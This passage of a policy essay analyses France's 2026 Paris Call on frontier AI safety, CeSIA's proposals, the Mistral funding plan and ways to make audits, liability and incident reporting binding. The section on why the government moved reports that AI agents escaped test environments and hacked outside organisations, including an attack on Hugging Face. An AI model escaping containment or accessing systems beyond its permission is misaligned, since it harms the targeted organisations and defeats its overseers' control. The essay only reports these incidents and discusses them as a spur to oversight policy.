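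Macron defends the declaration as a first step. According to Journal du Net, he told Les Echos that day that France would promote a European regulation and press the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same. Starting with a voluntary declaration has advantages. It took a few months to prepare, while a treaty would take years, and American companies could sign it even though their government would not. It also gives evaluators time to agree on methods before a parliament writes them into law, where mistakes are harder to correct.

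Macron launched an earlier Paris Call, for trust and security in cyberspace, in November 2018. About 80 states and 700 companies eventually supported that call, including the United States, which joined only in 2021, under a different president. So a French declaration can gain important signatories later. But the 2018 text is still voluntary, and it has not stopped governments from hacking one another.

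The argument about a first step is weakest for Europe. A voluntary agreement could reasonably come before a law in Canada or Japan, but France and the rest of the EU already have binding duties for the most powerful models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. European governments that want to regulate frontier AI can start by giving the AI Office enough staff and supporting it when a company objects.

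The declaration remained open to new signatures. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, published within days of the meeting, still listed six governments and ten companies and described it as unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Britain, which had not signed, offered the most definite plan for continuing the work. According to Libnanews, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute and intended to make AI a leading subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

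The G20 leaders' meeting under that presidency would be a sensible deadline. By then, the signatories could publish the first set of comparable evaluations, name the office that receives incident reports in each country, and say which experts have tested which models. This would cost little and require no treaty. If they have done none of it by the meeting, CeSIA's view of the first step will have proved correct.

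### Why the government moved

CeSIA and its allies had made roughly the same case since 2024, including before and after the 2025 Paris summit, where it was largely ignored. Their arguments alone therefore can't explain why the government changed its position in 2026. Something else must have made officials more receptive, and several explanations are plausible.

Claude Mythos Preview is one of them. In work with Mozilla, it found 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, CeSIA reported. Even a minister who does not believe in superintelligence could worry about what a hostile state might do with such a tool. In June, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI would transform attack and defence within months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds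 the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

The US government also acted, though it did less than CeSIA had hoped. In June, Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that the order expressly rejects compulsory licensing. The order made it easier for France to talk about testing without seeming hostile to the United States, and may help explain why a member of Trump's cabinet joined the November meeting. It may also have encouraged France to keep the promises voluntary.

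In a series of accidents over the summer, AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability* reported incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In one, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", its agents attacked Hugging Face. Both companies later signed the Paris Call.

These incidents alarmed people who have more influence over a finance ministry than any safety group does. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and head of the Financial Stability Board, told G20 finance officials that many countries had no procedures for managing the release of advanced models. The European Central Bank gave eurozone banks until 31 October to present plans for dealing with the threat. A minister is more likely to have heard this warning from a central bank governor than from a small Paris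 association.

The AI companies' leaders also helped. Altman and Amodei both called for slower development in 2026, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). Governments often hesitate to ask for safeguards because companies threaten to invest elsewhere, and this threat is less convincing from executives who are themselves asking for restraint. Their support can also explain why the promises are mild, since a company that expects regulation has good reason to prefer a declaration it can accept over a law that someone else writes.

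The incidents came in the summer, so they can't have led France to make AI safety a G7 aim by the spring or to invite AI executives to Évian in June. Mythos can't have prompted the G7 aim either if France set it before Anthropic's announcement. France had been planning its presidency for months, and a G7 host needs subjects on which it can hope for agreement. France may have put safety on the programme out of ordinary diplomatic ambition, and Mythos and the incidents may then have turned a minor item into a meeting at the Élysée.

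The declaration's wording also suggests that the summer's escaped AI agents influenced it more than French advocacy did. Its signatories put most emphasis on cybersecurity, incident reports, shutdown mechanisms and loss of control, as one would expect after such incidents. In a message reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron wrote that people had "already seen" that rapid progress brings real risks. The declaration omits CeSIA's most distinctive demand, for red lines that no developer may cross, which would probably have been more evident in the text if French advocacy had been the main cause.

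Advocates may still have influenced how the government responded. Officials who suddenly need a policy tend to use ideas already available, and by 2026 the safety groups had spent two years explaining independent evaluation, incident reporting and risk management. Bengio took part in the November meeting and was due to address the Security Council session in September. But he is one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and Macron would probably have invited him without CeSIA's encouragement. British and American evaluators had also been promoting the same measures. The models and the accidents probably made the government act, and a wide international group of experts supplied the measures it endorsed.

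### Does the Mistral plan contradict the Call?

Four days after the meeting, EU leaders gathered in Dublin for their first summit devoted to AI. Macron told Europeans they had "no time to lose" and should invest more and decide faster, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). Two days later he presented his €50 billion plan to give Mistral more computing capacity.

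A critic could say the president promised caution on Monday and acceleration by Friday. The government would answer that caution and acceleration belong together, since the signatories want foundations for safe adoption. António Costa, the president of the European Council, made the same point in Dublin when he said Europe had to make the most of the opportunities and control the risks. Canada also combines the two. Carney announced a $1.6 billion investment in the Canadian AI developer Cohere shortly before signing the Call with the company.

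A government can fund a developer and test its products without contradiction, but Macron's two promises will conflict whenever a test gives an unwelcome result. Three such conflicts are easy to foresee.

The Call's promise of shutdown mechanisms means very little for open-weight models unless the developer keeps its most dangerous models closed. Mistral can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but not a downloaded copy, and Hugging Face can only remove the download page. Keeping those models closed would be a serious concession for a company that markets openness as a form of independence.

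Timing is another problem, because Macron's wish to decide faster will count against slow evaluators. The French government has helped raise billions for Mistral, so it will be tempted to accept a shorter test. The same problem would arise with an American model, but the French state has much less to lose from delaying one.

Mistral also disagrees with OpenAI and Anthropic about the pace of development, and regards their calls for a slowdown as a tactic to protect the American lead. Arthur Mensch told the leaders in Dublin that Europe needed speed, money and close coordination. He could sincerely support evaluation and incident reports as well, since neither requires a slower pace if the models pass, and he has not yet had to choose between these measures and speed.

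The Call and the Mistral plan can form one policy if safety comes first when they conflict. The first Mistral model to reach the frontier will be a good test of that priority. Waiting for an independent evaluation before celebrating the release would show that the government takes the November promises seriously.

### What would make CeSIA's proposals binding

CeSIA's opinion poll covered four measures: international red lines, compulsory independent audits, stronger legal liability for AI providers, and compulsory incident reporting. All four overlap with the Paris Call or go beyond it. EU law already partly covers some of them, so the steps needed to make each one binding differ greatly.

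**Red lines** need the most new tools and powers. A binding limit requires a test, a numerical threshold and somebody with the power to stop a developer who exceeds it. The common evaluation framework could supply the test. The September appeal would have brought governments together when a model crossed a capability threshold, but meeting would not itself have stopped the developer. The quickest route is still through the EU's Code of Practice, where the AI Office could treat an agreed threshold as the limit of acceptable risk. A worldwide rule would need a treaty, and Trump's speech to the General Assembly suggests that the United States would not sign one soon.

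**Liability** is closer to existing law than most people realise. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised EU directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. But the directive protects individuals, so a hospital paralysed by an attack could not use it to recover its own losses. The Commission had also proposed a directive specifically on AI liability, but announced in the week of the 2025 Paris summit that it would withdraw the proposal.

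The signatories' promise to clarify liability for damage across borders could fill part of this gap, and nuclear liability law offers a model. Under a convention that governments signed in Paris in 1960, the operator of a nuclear plant pays for an accident even if it was not at fault. It must hold insurance or another financial guarantee, and victims in other member countries generally know which country's courts will hear their claims. In return, the law can cap what the operator pays, though since 2022 the cap has generally had to be at least €700 million.

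A similar rule for frontier models would give insurers a reason to inspect them. An insurer that might owe €700 million would ask about shutdown mechanisms before signing, probably more insistently than a diplomat would. But it would be hard to decide who the operator is. If a criminal alters an open-weight model and uses it in an attack, the developer, the website that hosted it and the company that rented out the computers could all blame somebody else. Settling this would require a new European law or a treaty between several governments.

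**Audits** are already partly compulsory in practice. Signatories of the Code of Practice must have qualified outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. The second exception is a problem because there are so few evaluators. The AI Office could narrow it by publishing a list of approved evaluators that includes INESIA's members. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, but only once the model is on the market. Requiring an independent audit before every release would probably take an amendment to the AI Act.

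Such an amendment should address the companies' best objection, that audits would delay releases. The American framework allows up to 30 days of government access before release. A European law could give auditors the same period and let the developer release the model if they had not objected by then. The auditors would need the finished model, enough computing power and a guarantee that the developer could not switch to a friendlier firm after a bad result.

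Macron may also have weakened the objection that models can't be certified before use. In the same week as the Call, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were to sign a charter on protecting children, and he said companies would accept the principle of auditing and certifying models before children used them. The charter is also voluntary, but a developer that accepts prior certification to protect children's mental health will find it hard to explain why the same procedure is impossible for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. CeSIA could ask every company that signed both texts to explain the difference.

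French groups could achieve something soonest on **incident reporting**. The AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but it mainly covers models on the European market, so an accident with a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory might not have to be reported. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that a test can go badly wrong.

France has a suitable bill pending. The Résilience bill would apply NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, to about 15,000 organisations in 18 sectors, Clubic reported. They would have to give warning of incidents within 24 hours. The most critical organisations could face fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover. For Mistral, 2 per cent would be about €20 million if it reached the revenue it hoped for in 2026. Deputies have added software publishers in committee, so AI developers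 might be covered.

NIS2 sets a minimum, and member states may go further, so a deputy could propose an amendment requiring any developer operating in France to tell ANSSI within 24 hours if an AI system gains unauthorised access to a computer, including during an internal test. This would turn one sentence of the Paris Call into a legal duty backed by a fine. The amendment would need to define reportable incidents carefully so that developers did not have to report harmless experiments on their own machines.

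The obstacle is the government's own delay. France should have adopted these rules by 17 October 2024, and in July 2026 the Commission took it to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to do so. The National Assembly was due to debate the bill on 7 October but took it off the agenda again the day before.
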